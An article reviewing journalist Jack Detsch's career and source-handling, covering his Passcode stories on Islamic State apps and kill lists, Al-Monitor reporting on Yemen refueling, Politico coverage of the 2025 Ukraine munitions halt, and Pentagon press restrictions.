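# Jack Detsch: career and national-security reporting

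## His career and the outlets he has worked for

Jack Detsch is an American journalist who covers the US military. After early jobs in public radio and at a magazine, he reported on cybersecurity for the Christian Science Monitor. Since about 2017, he has covered the Pentagon for Al-Monitor, which covers the Middle East; Foreign Policy, a magazine on international affairs; and Politico, a Washington political news organization that he joined in late 2024.

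Most of the public record of Jack Detsch's career comes from short biographies that his employers, a fellowship host and a journalists' association published. The job titles are probably accurate, since employers know whom they employ. The biographies give few dates, however, and because they are meant to present him well, their praise for particular stories deserves some caution.

### Radio, The Diplomat and Passcode

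Detsch worked in the San Francisco Bay Area for KQED and KALW, local affiliates of the public radio network NPR. He was also an editorial assistant at The Diplomat, a magazine about Asia and the Pacific, where he covered subjects from military problems in South Asia to robotics before he began writing about hackers. *Jack Detsch*, an undated staff biography from The Christian Science Monitor, lists these jobs without years and doesn't show clearly whether the radio work or the magazine came first.

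His first staff reporting job on record was at Passcode, the Monitor's section on digital security and privacy, at the newspaper's Boston headquarters. The Christian Science Church owns the Monitor and has published it since 1908. Mary Baker Eddy, who founded the Church, gave the paper the aim "to injure no man, but to bless all mankind". The Monitor describes its journalism as free of commercial influence, but that doesn't reveal much about how Church ownership affected a cybersecurity desk. The paper's general readership probably mattered more, because general readers need an explanation of what an encrypted app is before a story about one makes sense. Detsch started a podcast feature for Passcode in which digital security specialists brought listeners up to date, and the Monitor calls it educational.

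The Monitor also credits him with breaking stories at Passcode, including one about a news app that the jihadist group Islamic State created.

He then moved to Washington, still for the Monitor, and covered intelligence and defense as well as cybersecurity. The Monitor described his subject as the relationship between the White House, the spies, the Pentagon and the public. The new beat called for a different kind of reporting. A reporter in Boston can learn a good deal about an app by examining it, but intelligence agencies and the military keep most of their evidence to themselves, so a reporter has to get it from people.

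### How a Pentagon reporter works

Reporters gather some of their material in open settings, such as briefings where an official takes questions from the room. Group interviews are smaller and have stricter rules. In a transcript from November 21, 2024, the Defense Writers Group (2024), which hosts such interviews, set out its rules before questioning Lt. Gen. Philip Garrant, the head of Space Systems Command. The moderator asked the first question, then took questions that reporters had emailed in advance, then went around the table. Everything was on the record, so reporters could quote the general by name. They could record him to check their quotes but could not broadcast the recording. Reporters get reliable quotations this way, but everyone at the table hears the same answers, so scoops are presumably rare.

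Reporters also rely on documents such as budgets, orders and internal memos, some of them public and others leaked. *'It was leaked to us:' Army in chaos over Trump orders* (Detsch and Gould, 2025) reported on January 28, 2025 that the new administration's spending freezes and executive orders had caused disarray inside the Pentagon. Detsch shared the byline with Joe Gould of Politico. Among the people they quoted by name was Becca Wasser, a former Army official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who worried about the signal to arms manufacturers. An expert like Wasser can explain what an order might do to a factory, but a reporter needs documents or somebody who was there to learn what people inside the Pentagon did when the order arrived.

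The source is often unnamed, meaning that the reporter knows who it is but agrees not to publish the name, usually to protect the source's job. Stewart (2026), in *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information*, reported for Reuters that Lt. Gen. Brett Sylvia, a senior planner on the military's Joint Staff, had lost his post over accusations of leaking classified material to the public. Much of what officials tell reporters is not classified, but a case like this is likely to make people in uniform more hesitant to talk to reporters. Anonymity also prevents readers from judging whether a source was well placed or had a grudge.

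Detsch has reported from 17 countries, according to Military Reporters & Editors (2025), an association of journalists who cover the military. It mentions a US-run airbase in the Somali desert and the cockpit of a Swedish fast assault craft in the Stockholm archipelago. Such trips are valuable because they let a reporter see things for himself, but a military host provides the access and chooses the route.

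### Al-Monitor and Foreign Policy

Detsch left the Monitor for Al-Monitor, where he became Pentagon correspondent, probably in 2017. The year is an inference from his portrait, which Al-Monitor keeps in an image folder for 2017. This is weak evidence for when he started the job, because the folder only shows when somebody uploaded the photograph. The pictures beside his last Al-Monitor stories are in folders for March and April 2020, which fits with the start of his next job.

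Jamal Daniel, an Arab American businessman, launched Al-Monitor in 2012. The site serves people who follow the Middle East closely, many of them for a living, so Detsch covered the whole Defense Department but focused on what it was doing in that region. His stories from early 2020 ran with photographs of rockets near Taji, a camp north of Baghdad that housed American troops; a Patriot air-defense launcher in the United Arab Emirates; a US patrol on Syria's border with Turkey; and missiles displayed by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Another photograph shows a congressional hearing on the Pentagon's 2021 budget, presumably because the budget affected the region. His coverage of the Trump administration's Yemen policy won an award from the Forum on the Arms Trade in 2019.

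Detsch was a staff writer at Foreign Policy from 2020 to 2024, according to the magazine's *Jack Detsch*. The political scientist Samuel Huntington and Warren Demian Manshel founded Foreign Policy in 1970, and the Washington Post Company, now Graham Holdings, bought it in 2008. The magazine covers the whole world, and many of its readers are diplomats, officials and academics.

His beat widened accordingly. In his last months there, his stories ran with pictures from the July 2024 NATO summit in Washington, a protest outside the Democratic convention in Chicago, the UN General Assembly in September and the Israeli airstrikes on Beirut. That range seems more typical of a diplomatic correspondent than a Pentagon reporter, although his title covered both the Pentagon and national security. He also spent a good part of these years covering the war in Ukraine. Military Reporters & Editors describes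 him as one of the first reporters to get into the International Donor Coordination Center, which Western countries set up after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

The strongest claim for his work at the magazine comes from the Heinrich Böll Foundation (Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung), a German political foundation close to the Green party. Its *Jack Detsch* credits him with numerous stories that lawmakers used to press the Trump and Biden administrations on issues including arms control and Chinese foreign investment. If this is true, it shows that his reporting had influence, since congressional staff have usually looked into a story before a member cites it. But the foundation was introducing its own guest, and it doesn't identify the stories or the lawmakers.

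The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung hosted Detsch as a Transatlantic Media Fellow. The foundation's Washington office runs the fellowship, which supports American reporters who want to work on European subjects. Detsch planned to report on Europe's attempt to revive its defense industry and policy in the face of the Russian threat, including the build-up of NATO's battle groups, the multinational units that the alliance keeps in its eastern member states. He also planned to cover Ukrainian civilians' efforts to supply and support the front. Another fellow, Sam Skove of the military news site Defense One, planned to report from Poland on the training of Ukrainian troops, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Sam Skove*.

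These were plans, and the foundation's undated page does not list any articles that resulted from them. Detsch did go to Ukraine in the fall of 2024, while he still worked for the magazine. *Foreign Policy's Jack Detsch talks about his recent visit to Ukraine* (2024), from the Colorado radio station KOA, is dated October 28. The second half of his plan would have required such a trip, but neither the station nor the foundation connects the visit with the fellowship, and he may have made it for the magazine.

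### Politico

Three weeks later, the same station, KOA, identified him as a Politico reporter in *POLITICO Reporter Jack Detsch on Ukraine using US made missiles in Russia* (2024), dated November 19. If KOA kept his title current, he changed jobs between the two broadcasts. His colleague Robbie Gramer had already moved from Foreign Policy to Politico. *POLITICO announces Transatlantic Security Team*, an undated announcement in Editor & Publisher, introduced Gramer as the new lead writer of Politico's national security newsletter.

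Politico, which the German media company Axel Springer bought in 2021, has a core readership of people who work in and around government, and its editors talk about defense in those terms. *Politico hires Satter to cover defense* (Roush, 2026) reproduces a June 2026 staff memo in which the editors said they wanted their new reporter to get "inside the power dynamics" among defense officials and lawmakers. Detsch's job description there is similar. He covers the Pentagon, the military services and the combatant commands, which are the headquarters that direct US forces in a given region or field, and he follows "personalities" along with troops, planes and tanks.

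In 2025, Military Reporters & Editors gave its breaking-news award for newsrooms with more than 20 reporters to a series by Detsch and his colleagues that was almost entirely about personalities. Over eight days that April, Detsch and Daniel Lippman reported that the Pentagon had put two top officials on leave in a leak investigation, then that it had suspended a third, and then that a senior aide to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was leaving his post. A fourth article, with Rachael Bade and Paul McLeary, described the rivalries around Hegseth. The judges singled out the discovery that the firings were part of a wider leak investigation. They were journalists who know the beat, so they could judge the difficulty of the reporting better than an employer could. Prize juries do not normally re-interview sources, though, so the award does not independently confirm the facts.

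By then the Pentagon had begun to push reporters out. In a February 2025 memo, the department told several large outlets, including Politico, to vacate their workspaces in the building and make room for others, according to WORLD's *Reporters take sides on Pentagon press rules*. In September it introduced new rules for press badges. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, journalists had to pledge to get approval before releasing information they had gathered at the Pentagon, even if it was unclassified, and officials could revoke the badge of anyone they reasonably judged a security risk.

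Negotiations softened the text a little. The Pentagon Press Association (2025) acknowledged on October 8 that reporters no longer had to express agreement with the policy, though they still had to sign the document or give up their access. The revised version also made department staff, instead of reporters, responsible for seeking authorization. WORLD reported that it still denied First Amendment protection to anyone who sought leaks from personnel. For a reporter who depends on unnamed sources, that provision is a bigger threat than losing a desk, because asking officials for information they are not supposed to share is a large part of the job. Tom Bowman of NPR, who had held a press pass for 28 years, responded that of course he had solicited information, and "It's called journalism" (TheWrap, *Pentagon Reporters Lament Losing Access as Hegseth Standoff Escalates*). The nation's leadership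 called the rules "common sense" and the press "very disruptive".

In *Journalists turn in access badges, exit Pentagon*, Bauder (2025) reported for the Associated Press that dozens of reporters handed in their badges on October 15. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Pentagon Press Corps Is Gone* (2025) put it at nearly everyone who had a desk in the pressroom. Neither article mentions what Detsch did with his badge. A month later, the review's *Yes! You There in the Front, in the Red Hat!* (2025) described veteran reporters who could not get the Pentagon to answer their calls. It also reported that the department's press officers had stayed away from the November conference of Military Reporters & Editors, the annual meeting where the association hands out its prizes.

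The New York Times sued in December. On March 20, 2026, a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to stop enforcing rules that he had found unconstitutional, and on April 9 he ruled that a revised policy violated that order. The rulings did not restore the old routine of briefings. When Hegseth denounced impeachment charges against him at a briefing in November 2026, Myers (2026) called the briefing "rare" in the headline, *Hegseth denounces impeachment charges in rare press briefing*. Reporters have had to rely more on their remaining sources, including Congress. In a June memo, Politico praised its new hire, Mark Satter, for his strong sources in Congress and for scoops on "an increasingly closed defense apparatus".

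For its own security conference on May 12, 2026, Politico (2026) billed Detsch as its defense reporter and scheduled him to interview Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering. The agenda also shows a little of how Politico makes money. It has headings for sponsors and a separate session with an executive of Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, moderated by Politico's chief commercial officer. The reporters on the program were scheduled to question officials and lawmakers, so Politico at least kept its newsroom out of the Lockheed Martin session.

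That agenda is the latest dated evidence that Detsch held the job. The June memo does not name the other reporters on the team. There is no sign that he has left, but his position at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

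## Cybersecurity stories built on online material and security researchers

The Monitor credits Detsch with uncovering an Islamic State news app for Android phones. In *Islamic State adds smartphone app to its communications arsenal*, Detsch (2015) reported on December 3 that the group was offering the app in private channels on Telegram, an encrypted chat service. The Paris attacks had happened only weeks before, and politicians in the US and abroad were criticizing technology companies for selling encryption that terrorists could use. Any report of new Islamic State software was likely to get a lot of attention, some of it careless.

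### What the app did and how it spread

Detsch did not name the app or describe its screens, but a week later Fortune's *ISIS Has a New Weapon* (Reisinger, 2015) did both. The app was called Amaq Agency, after a news agency with ties to Islamic State. It opened on a scrolling news feed with icons for playing videos, including footage of executions and battlefield victories. Users could change the text size and have the app check for new posts automatically, and the developers could send out new versions. None of these features let users message each other, so the app was more like a newspaper's app than WhatsApp. The two articles almost certainly describe the same app, since both credit the same group with finding it on Telegram.

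All of Islamic State's mobile apps were for Android because iPhones did not allow sideloading, which means installing a program from outside the official app store, Rita Katz explained in Motherboard in 2016. Katz directs the SITE Intelligence Group, a private firm that monitors jihadists online. Most people install Android apps from Google's Play Store, where Google can reject or remove them. Islamic State instead shared a link on Telegram, and followers could download and install the file without Google's involvement.

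Twitter can delete an account from its own computers, which cuts off every follower at once. A sideloaded app is harder to remove because it is stored on each follower's phone and has no store listing to take down. The Afghan Taliban put an app in Google's store in April 2016, and it was gone within days.

Islamic State's app still had weak points. The site where new users could download it had disappeared by January 2016, according to Fortune's *ISIS Has Its Own Secure Messaging App* (2016). The app also got its news from a server, and if somebody blocked or attacked that server, existing users might stop seeing anything new. Ben FitzGerald of the Center for a New American Security told The Christian Science Monitor that commercial technology suited the group better, because "You can't shut down something like WhatsApp." Millions of ordinary people use WhatsApp, but hardly anyone would object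 if a government disabled the Amaq app.

### Where the story came from

Detsch's main source was Michael Smith II, the chief operating officer of Kronos Advisory, a defense consulting firm. Smith told him that Ghost Security Group, an independent collective, had discovered the app. Detsch also reported that Smith was the collective's liaison to American counterterrorism officials, so readers could see that Smith worked with the group, but they could not tell whether anyone else had opened the file. Detsch attributed his account of the app's purpose to "security experts tracking the group", but Smith was the only expert he quoted on the app itself.

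Gizmodo later looked into the arrangement. Ghost Security Group said it had 16 volunteers, who passed what they found to a leader called DigitaShadow. He chose what to send Smith, who forwarded it to officials he would not name. A member of a rival group alleged that the volunteers sold their intelligence through Kronos. Smith denied making any profit and compared the work to a lawyer's pro bono cases, though he said he was open to finding revenue for the volunteers. Even if the allegation was false, both Ghost Security Group and Smith stood to gain from press coverage of a discovery.

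Reisinger also credited Ghost Security Group, and the screenshots he described came from Smith's Twitter account, so his article adds detail to Detsch's but does not independently confirm it.

A month later, relying on these sources led to serious reporting errors. On January 12, 2016, the news site Defense One reported, based on a claim by Ghost Security Group, that Islamic State had an app called Alrawi for sending encrypted messages. Newsweek, Fortune, TechCrunch and many others repeated the claim. In *The myth of the ISIS encrypted messaging app*, O'Neill found that the Defense One reporter had never seen Alrawi and that the screenshots in the coverage showed a different program. Ghost Security Group eventually sent O'Neill's outlet, the Daily Dot, a file that could neither send nor encrypt messages. Khalil Sehnaoui, a security specialist who examined it, found little more than a button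 for transferring files over Bluetooth. It was built with App Inventor, a simple MIT tool intended mainly for children.

Ghost Security Group then told Defense One that Alrawi appeared to be a file-sharing app after all. The group insisted that another version had offered basic messaging, but Defense One could not confirm this (*ISIS Communications App*, 2016).

The Alrawi episode is a good reason to distrust the collective's technical judgment, but it undermines Detsch's story less. Smith had described the Amaq app to him as a "broadcast capability", which fits what Reisinger reported. Detsch also quoted people who doubted that such tools mattered much for planning attacks. Fred Cate, a cybersecurity expert at Indiana University, said that a careful terrorist would keep operational messages well away from outreach, ideally on different devices. Katz doubted that anyone planning another attack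 like the one in Paris would use Telegram, since people in the same place can talk in person.

Detsch's opening sentence was less precise, calling the app "custom communications software", which a hurried reader could take to mean a messaging app. The distinction mattered because in December 2015 Representative Michael McCaul, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, told CNN that Islamic State had built its own encrypted messaging app. O'Neill thought McCaul was probably relying on Ghost Security Group. Nobody had yet reported on Alrawi, so McCaul may have misunderstood a report about the news app, although his office could not confirm the source of his claim.

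### Six apps and some fakes

Katz provided better confirmation six months later, because SITE follows Islamic State's channels itself and she did not have to rely on Ghost Security Group. She dated the Amaq app to November 29, 2015, four days before Detsch's article, and called it Islamic State's first. Bellingcat's *The Jihadists' Digital Toolbox* puts the release in December, which could be only days later.

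Katz counted at least six official mobile apps in about six months:

| Release date | App |
| --- | --- |
| November 29, 2015 | Amaq news |
| January 30, 2016 | Al-Bayan radio |
| April 17, 2016 | English version of the Amaq app |
| April 21, 2016 | Propaganda in French |
| May 2, 2016 | Propaganda in Turkish |
| May 10, 2016 | Arabic alphabet for children, illustrated with weapons |

The total depends slightly on whether a translation counts as a new app. Smith predicted to Detsch that the group would work harder to control the distribution of its own material, and that prediction held up well even on a stricter count.

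On June 1, 2016, Amaq warned followers that "dubious sources" were circulating a fake version of its app to spy on users. Supporters spread a second warning, which mentioned fake copies of the radio app as well and told people to check a file's digital fingerprint before opening it. The fingerprint, or checksum, is a short code computed from the file's contents. If somebody has altered the file, the code will almost certainly not match the one the developers published.

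Sideloading had made this kind of trick easier because, although it let the group avoid Google's control, it left followers without a store to vet what they installed. Android Authority's *Terrorists terrified of fake Android apps spying on them* (2016) noted that the official channels were down so often that frustrated followers turned to copies from elsewhere.

The main evidence for the fake apps is Islamic State's warnings, which are fairly believable because the group had little to gain from telling supporters that its apps might be traps. Katz suspected governments or vigilantes of making the fakes. The US military had a motive, since it was working to disrupt the group's online media. KCUR (2019) carried an NPR report on that secret cyber operation, called Operation Glowing Symphony, for which the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command had created a joint task force. Few details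 of the operation are public, so it is unknown whether it was connected to the fake apps.

### The kill lists

The Christian Science Monitor also credits Detsch with breaking stories about "kill lists" of Americans, whose personal details Islamic State supporters published to mark them as targets. His biography does not give the stories' titles, but one is probably *Thousands of New Yorkers named as apparent Islamic State targets*, which Passcode published on April 27, 2016.

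A group calling itself the United Cyber Caliphate posted the names and addresses of 3,600 New Yorkers on Telegram. Independent security analysts found the list and showed it to Passcode, which based its reporting on the document itself. Earlier lists had mostly targeted military personnel, officials and diplomats, but this one mostly named private citizens. Motherboard's *When ISIS Hackers Call You Out By Name* described the same shift that June. Passcode did not name anyone on the list.

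The FBI confirmed that it knew of the threats and was contacting the people concerned, but a spokeswoman would not discuss the threats' credibility. IT Security Guru's *ISIS-linked hackers target 3000 New Yorkers* (2016) suggests that NBC New York's report came a day or two after Passcode's, which supports the Monitor's claim to a scoop.

Other outlets also reported that the list existed but differed on its contents. NBC reported about 3,000 names, while The Wall Street Journal, in an extract in OODA Loop's *Islamic State 'Kill Lists' Grow in Length, Targeting Ordinary Americans* (2016), reported more than 2,000 New Yorkers. Duplicate entries or addresses outside the city might explain the gap. The Journal reported that counterterrorism officials knew of no government connections among the people listed, but Asia Times cited reports that a few worked for the State Department or Homeland Security.

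The danger posed by the list is harder to judge. Matt Ortiz of SITE told Passcode that no earlier list had led to a physical attack and that this one seemed to be "mainly a fear tactic". A source quoted in The Daily Star's *IS-linked hackers post target list of New Yorkers* said law enforcement saw no credible threat, but the Journal found the authorities divided. Smith, also quoted in Passcode, thought the list was meant to push hesitant supporters into acting. He and Ortiz could both be right, since a list that frightens thousands of people could also lead one reader to attack.

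The lists were poor evidence of hacking skill. Asia Times cited a Reuters source who said some of the New York information was out of date. When the same hackers claimed to have broken into the State Department, a research institute noted that most of the details they released were in public records, Halpern reported in *Pro-ISIS Hackers Claim to Have Personal Details of State Department Employees*. The Congressional Research Service quoted an FBI official who credited Islamic State with "strong intent" to carry out cyberattacks but low capability. A later list, described in Snopes' *Another ISIS Kill List Released* (2016), had 8,318 names, 7,848 of them American, but its length alone doesn't suggest that the hackers had become more skilled.

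### The podcast and the connected battlefield

The podcast feature that Detsch started was probably a set of extra episodes of an existing program. New America (2015), a Washington think tank, launched *The Cybersecurity Podcast* with Passcode that March, with Peter W. Singer of New America and Sara Sorcher of Passcode as hosts. New America and The Christian Science Monitor's episode list for the podcast includes three extras that Detsch presented, all built from live events.

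One covered what the US should learn from the hack that cut power to more than 200,000 people in western Ukraine in December 2015. Its speakers included the deputy secretary of energy, the chief executive of the utility Southern Company and Robert Lee, a security specialist who had investigated the attack. Another dealt with securing internet-connected devices after hackers had used such devices in a large attack. The third was about the cybersecurity problems facing the new Trump administration.

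In these episodes, listeners could hear named experts speak for themselves, which they couldn't do with an anonymous collective on Telegram. But speakers at a public event represent their employers, and the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of American electric companies, sponsored the power grid episode. That doesn't make the discussion wrong, but it probably didn't include the harshest criticism of the utilities.

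Passcode also covered military technology. It is not clear whether Detsch wrote *A more connected military means new battlefield glitches, too*, but the article is a useful example of the section's reporting from public documents. It covered a $52 million Army project to connect soldiers' uniforms, sensors and vehicles to military networks. It drew on the Army's notice seeking bids, which is good evidence of what the Army wanted to buy but can't show whether the equipment would work. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, warned that an enemy who hacked the sensors could fake a chemical attack. William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said some of the Army's earlier mobile apps had failed because the devices couldn't get reliable reception.

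### Counting users and naming culprits

Online material is most useful for establishing whether a tool exists and what it does, because a second specialist can open the same file, which is how Sehnaoui could show that the Alrawi file was not a messaging app. It is much less useful for counting users. Reisinger noted that nobody knew how many people had downloaded the Amaq app, and a file passed around on Telegram has no public download counter. The membership of the Telegram channels would have been a poor substitute because it included people spying on the group, such as Ghost Security Group, which had found the app by infiltrating one of the channels.

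Finding out who is behind a list is harder still. In August 2015, a pro-Islamic State group posted the details of more than 1,400 military and government personnel. According to The Washington Times (2015), a Pentagon spokesman said the data looked old or incorrect and compared the passwords to ones people might make up to register for an event online.

The data had apparently come from a real theft. *Computer hack helped feed an Islamic State death list* (Dissent, 2016) reproduced a report by Tim Johnson that traced a list of 1,351 personnel to the hacking of an Illinois internet retailer. This was probably the same list, which would explain the weak passwords, since customers had chosen them for a shopping site. The hacker had demanded two bitcoins, then worth about $500, from the retailer. According to the West Point study *Doxing Defacements*, he was Ardit Ferizi, a Kosovar computer science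 student in Malaysia who had been sending personal data to Islamic State members in Syria since April 2015. He was linked to the list only when Malaysian authorities arrested him and American prosecutors charged him. The analysts who brought Passcode the New York list the following spring could not tell where its names had come from.

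## Pentagon stories built on officials' accounts

At Al-Monitor, Detsch wrote about decisions officials made in private and bills only the Pentagon could see, so readers often had to wait to learn whether anyone else could confirm what officials had told him.

### Yemen and the refueling bill

Detsch won his 2019 award for coverage of Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition had been bombing the Houthis since March 2015 with American help. That help included refueling coalition warplanes in flight so they could stay in the air longer and fly farther. By August 2016, American tanker planes had flown more than 1,100 sorties and pumped about 40 million pounds of fuel, according to Air Force Times (2022).

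Al-Monitor covered the refueling closely. As its Pentagon correspondent, Detsch probably wrote at least some of the stories, but his byline on them is unconfirmed.

One of these stories, Al-Monitor's *Intel* (2018), examined why the US stopped refueling the Saudi-led coalition's planes. The Washington Post had broken the news on November 9, 2018, and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis confirmed it that night. The Pentagon and the Saudis both said that Riyadh had made the decision because it could now refuel its own planes. An unnamed former US official called it "a cynical move to try to head off Congress", where Democrats who wanted to cut support for the coalition had won the House three days earlier.

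The timing supports the former official. But people who have left government often don't know why their successors did something. This one also told Al-Monitor, "I'd heard Mattis was close after the school bus strike", meaning a Saudi airstrike in August that killed more than 40 children. If Mattis had been close to ending the refueling since August, the election can't be the whole explanation. The former official was largely right to predict that the move would not work, because Congress went on to pass a resolution to cut off military assistance in Yemen, and Trump had to veto it.

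Mattis had played down the refueling that month, saying that the US served only 20% of Saudi bombing runs. The Pentagon had not properly charged the coalition for it, as The Atlantic revealed in December 2018 from a Defense Department letter. The article, which Defense One (2018) also ran, put the cost at possibly "tens of millions of dollars". The Office of Senator Jack Reed, which credited the discovery to an inquiry by the senator, gave the total as $331 million. The letter was good evidence that the Pentagon had made a mistake, but evidently not of how large the mistake was.

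Al-Monitor (2019) reported in April that the coalition had started to pay. The Pentagon was the source, and its spokeswoman Rebecca Rebarich said the same on the record to Turkey's Anadolu Agency, in a statement that Yeni Şafak published. She said the department had revised the bill to about $299 million for fuel, refueling and flight hours, and expected the coalition to pay all of it.

This is about as reliable as an official's account gets, because a named person vouched for it and the department would have been embarrassed if the money had not arrived. Still, both reports relied on the Pentagon, which had got this same bill wrong for more than three years.

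Other reporters could follow up the story because it gave a specific figure. Air Force Times found that the Saudis still owed $17 million in 2022, and The Intercept (2024) put the debt at $15 million. The coalition had therefore paid about 95% of the bill, and Rebarich's forecast was close but wrong. Nancy Okail of the Center for International Policy, a Washington think tank, told The Intercept that the sum mattered less than the Pentagon's refusal to discuss it. The 2018 dispute over motives involved no such figure, so nobody can check it in the same way.

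### The award and the claim of influence

The award came from the Forum on the Arms Trade, which keeps a public list of experts on weapons sales. It was probably decided by one of the Forum's quarterly "exemplary media" polls, which ran from 2017 to 2019 according to the Forum's *Journalists Reporting on Forum-related Topics*. The Forum's experts nominated reporters and articles that uncovered new information or explained the arms trade well, and an online vote decided the winner. The Forum's *Vote* (2018) described one set of nominees as "just a sample of good reporting" and barred previous winners from competing again.

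Articles about Yemen did well in these polls. Forum on the Arms Trade's *Iona Craig* (2018) records that Craig won the poll for the last quarter of 2017 with a Guardian article on how the Saudi air campaign targeted Yemen's food supplies. A nomination from people who study arms sales for a living is a compliment, but the vote is weaker evidence of quality because it depends on who took part.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's larger claim, that lawmakers used Detsch's stories for Foreign Policy, remains untested. The best evidence would be a letter, hearing transcript or bill that cites one of his articles on arms control or Chinese investment.

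Weaker evidence of influence is hard to interpret, as the refueling bill shows. In June 2019, two months after Al-Monitor reported the first payment, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill required the Pentagon to notify Congress every month of what the coalition still owed, Al-Monitor reported. But Reed had been asking about the money since the previous year and had his own channel to the Pentagon, so the Senate may well have written the same provision without Al-Monitor's coverage.

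### The July 2025 halt in munitions for Ukraine

On July 1, 2025, Politico reported that the Pentagon had stopped sending Ukraine some of the munitions the US had promised. Detsch probably worked on the story, because he discussed it on KOA radio in *POLITICO reporter Jack Detsch on the US halting some munitions for Ukraine*, but his byline is unconfirmed.

Politico's *Pentagon halting some promised munitions for Ukraine* (2025) attributed its account to "three people familiar with the issue", who could have been Pentagon planners, congressional aides or foreign diplomats. According to them, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, drove the decision after a review of stockpiles raised concerns that the US was running low on artillery rounds, air defense missiles and precision munitions. A summary of the article by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, *Pentagon halts delivery of some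 air defense missiles, munitions to Ukraine*, adds that the initial decision was made in early June. It took effect weeks later, during some of Russia's largest missile and drone attacks on civilian targets.

That evening, the White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the decision put "America's interests first" and followed a review of military aid to countries around the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon halts some weapons shipments to Ukraine, citing low US stockpiles* (2025). The Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, confirmed the halt the next day. In Defense One's *Pentagon confirms it’s holding up weapons promised to Ukraine* (2025), he declined to say which weapons were on hold, when the hold had begun or who was behind the review. Defense One credited both The Wall Street Journal and Politico with breaking the news, so the two may have shared the scoop.

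Reporters had to get the list of weapons from other sources. Bloomberg Government's *US Halts Key Ukraine Weapons Deliveries Amid Russian Barrage* (2025) took its list from Nick Schifrin of PBS NewsHour. The Associated Press story *Air defense missiles among weaponry US is withholding from Ukraine*, published by iNFOnews, relied on an unnamed official and an unnamed former national security official. *America First* (2025), an analysis by Kohut, Sienicki and Wilk for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, used Ukrainian sources.

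| Account | Weapons on hold |
| --- | --- |
| Bloomberg Government | 155 mm artillery shells, Stinger missiles, Patriot batteries, Hellfire missiles |
| iNFOnews | Howitzer rounds, Patriot missiles, GMLRS guided rockets, Hellfire missiles |
| Kohut and colleagues | 155 mm artillery shells, Patriot missiles, GMLRS guided rockets, Hellfire, Stinger and Sparrow missiles, spare parts |

The lists mostly agree. Patriot "batteries" is probably a mistake, since a battery is a whole unit with its own radar and launchers, and the Pentagon was counting munitions. The Ukrainian list is the longest. Ukrainians were well placed to know what had not arrived, though they also had a reason to make the loss sound serious.

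Similar lists in several outlets may not be independent confirmation. An official who spoke to Politico on Tuesday could have spoken to the Associated Press on Wednesday, and readers cannot tell. This uncertainty matters a good deal for the details that Parnell withheld, but hardly affects the existence of the halt, which Kelly and Parnell confirmed under their own names.

It is less clear who ordered the halt. Politico reported that Colby had driven the decision, which leaves open whether someone else gave the order. Hlushchenko (2025), summarizing Politico's story for the news site Ukrainska Pravda in *Pentagon suspends delivery of certain weapons and munitions to Ukraine*, wrote that Colby had made the decision himself. Hlushchenko also cited NBC News, which reported that Hegseth had ordered the halt. At his briefing, Parnell stressed that the decision to fulfill munitions obligations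 still rested with Trump, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Says It’s Cutting Military Aid to Ukraine*.

These accounts can all be roughly true. An undersecretary runs a review and makes a recommendation, the secretary orders it, and the president can overrule them both. But the halt was unpopular in Congress, and anyone who wanted to blame Colby or protect Hegseth had a motive to name Colby. Readers didn't know enough about Politico's three sources to allow for that, though Politico presumably did.

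The accounts are also hard to reconcile on who knew about the pause beforehand. Kelly defended it within hours of the first reports, but a week later an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) described it as a surprise to the White House. A press office can defend a decision it has only just heard about, so her statement is strong evidence that the pause was real but weak evidence that Trump had approved it in advance.

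The same report said the US had resumed some deliveries, including 155 mm shells and GMLRS rockets. It cited two officials who asked for anonymity because the government had not announced the details. Such anonymity is fairly routine and doesn't imply that the officials disagreed with the policy or were exposing anything.

Politico was right that the Pentagon had stopped the shipments, but their resumption makes it harder to judge whether low stockpiles were the reason. If the US had too few 155 mm shells to spare on July 1, it can't have had many more on July 9. Perhaps the shortage was less serious than the reviewers feared, or perhaps somebody senior decided that Ukraine needed the shells more. Politico's sources could report that officials were worried about stockpiles, but the figures needed to check whether the worry was justified are largely secret.

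### Unnamed sources under the new press rules

If the Pentagon's September 2025 press rules had applied in July, a reporter might have lost his badge for asking a Pentagon employee which missiles were on hold, even though the department's spokesman confirmed the halt a day after the story appeared.

On this story, at least, the press had a better case than the Pentagon, though the department has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A list of the missiles that Ukraine is not getting would help a Russian officer plan air raids. But if reporters had needed approval to publish, the Pentagon would have controlled when anyone heard about the halt. By Politico's account, it had made the decision weeks earlier without announcing it. NOTUS described "bipartisan shock" in Congress, which suggests that many lawmakers also learned of the halt from the news.

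Official briefings would not have supplied the missing information. Parnell's July 2 briefing was only his second since the administration took office in January, according to NOTUS, and he used it to confirm what reporters already knew.

Most of the press corps handed in their badges that October, but according to *2026 PRIZE OF EXCELLENCE AWARDEE*, the Association of Foreign Press Correspondents' profile of the broadcaster Carla Babb, the administration revoked most of the credentials. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because reporters who refused to sign would have lost their access anyway.

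Losing access to the Pentagon probably hurts stories like the munitions one more than most. A reporter with a desk inside can walk down the corridor and take a tip to a second official without leaving the phone or message records that a leak investigator can look for.

Reporters also had fewer chances to meet officials elsewhere. The November conference that the department's press officers skipped was supposed to include an off-the-record session with public affairs officers from several branches of the military, according to Military Reporters and Editors' *MRE Announces the Winners of 2025 Journalism Contest* (2025). Reporters can't publish what they hear in such sessions, but they learn which officers will take their calls.

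The removal in 2026 of a general accused of leaking may change who talks to reporters as well as how many people do. Former officials and congressional aides risk much less by talking than serving planners, who could lose their careers. Reporters may therefore rely more on people further from the decision, like the one who had only "heard" what Mattis was thinking.

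## Drone and military-technology stories built on battlefield figures

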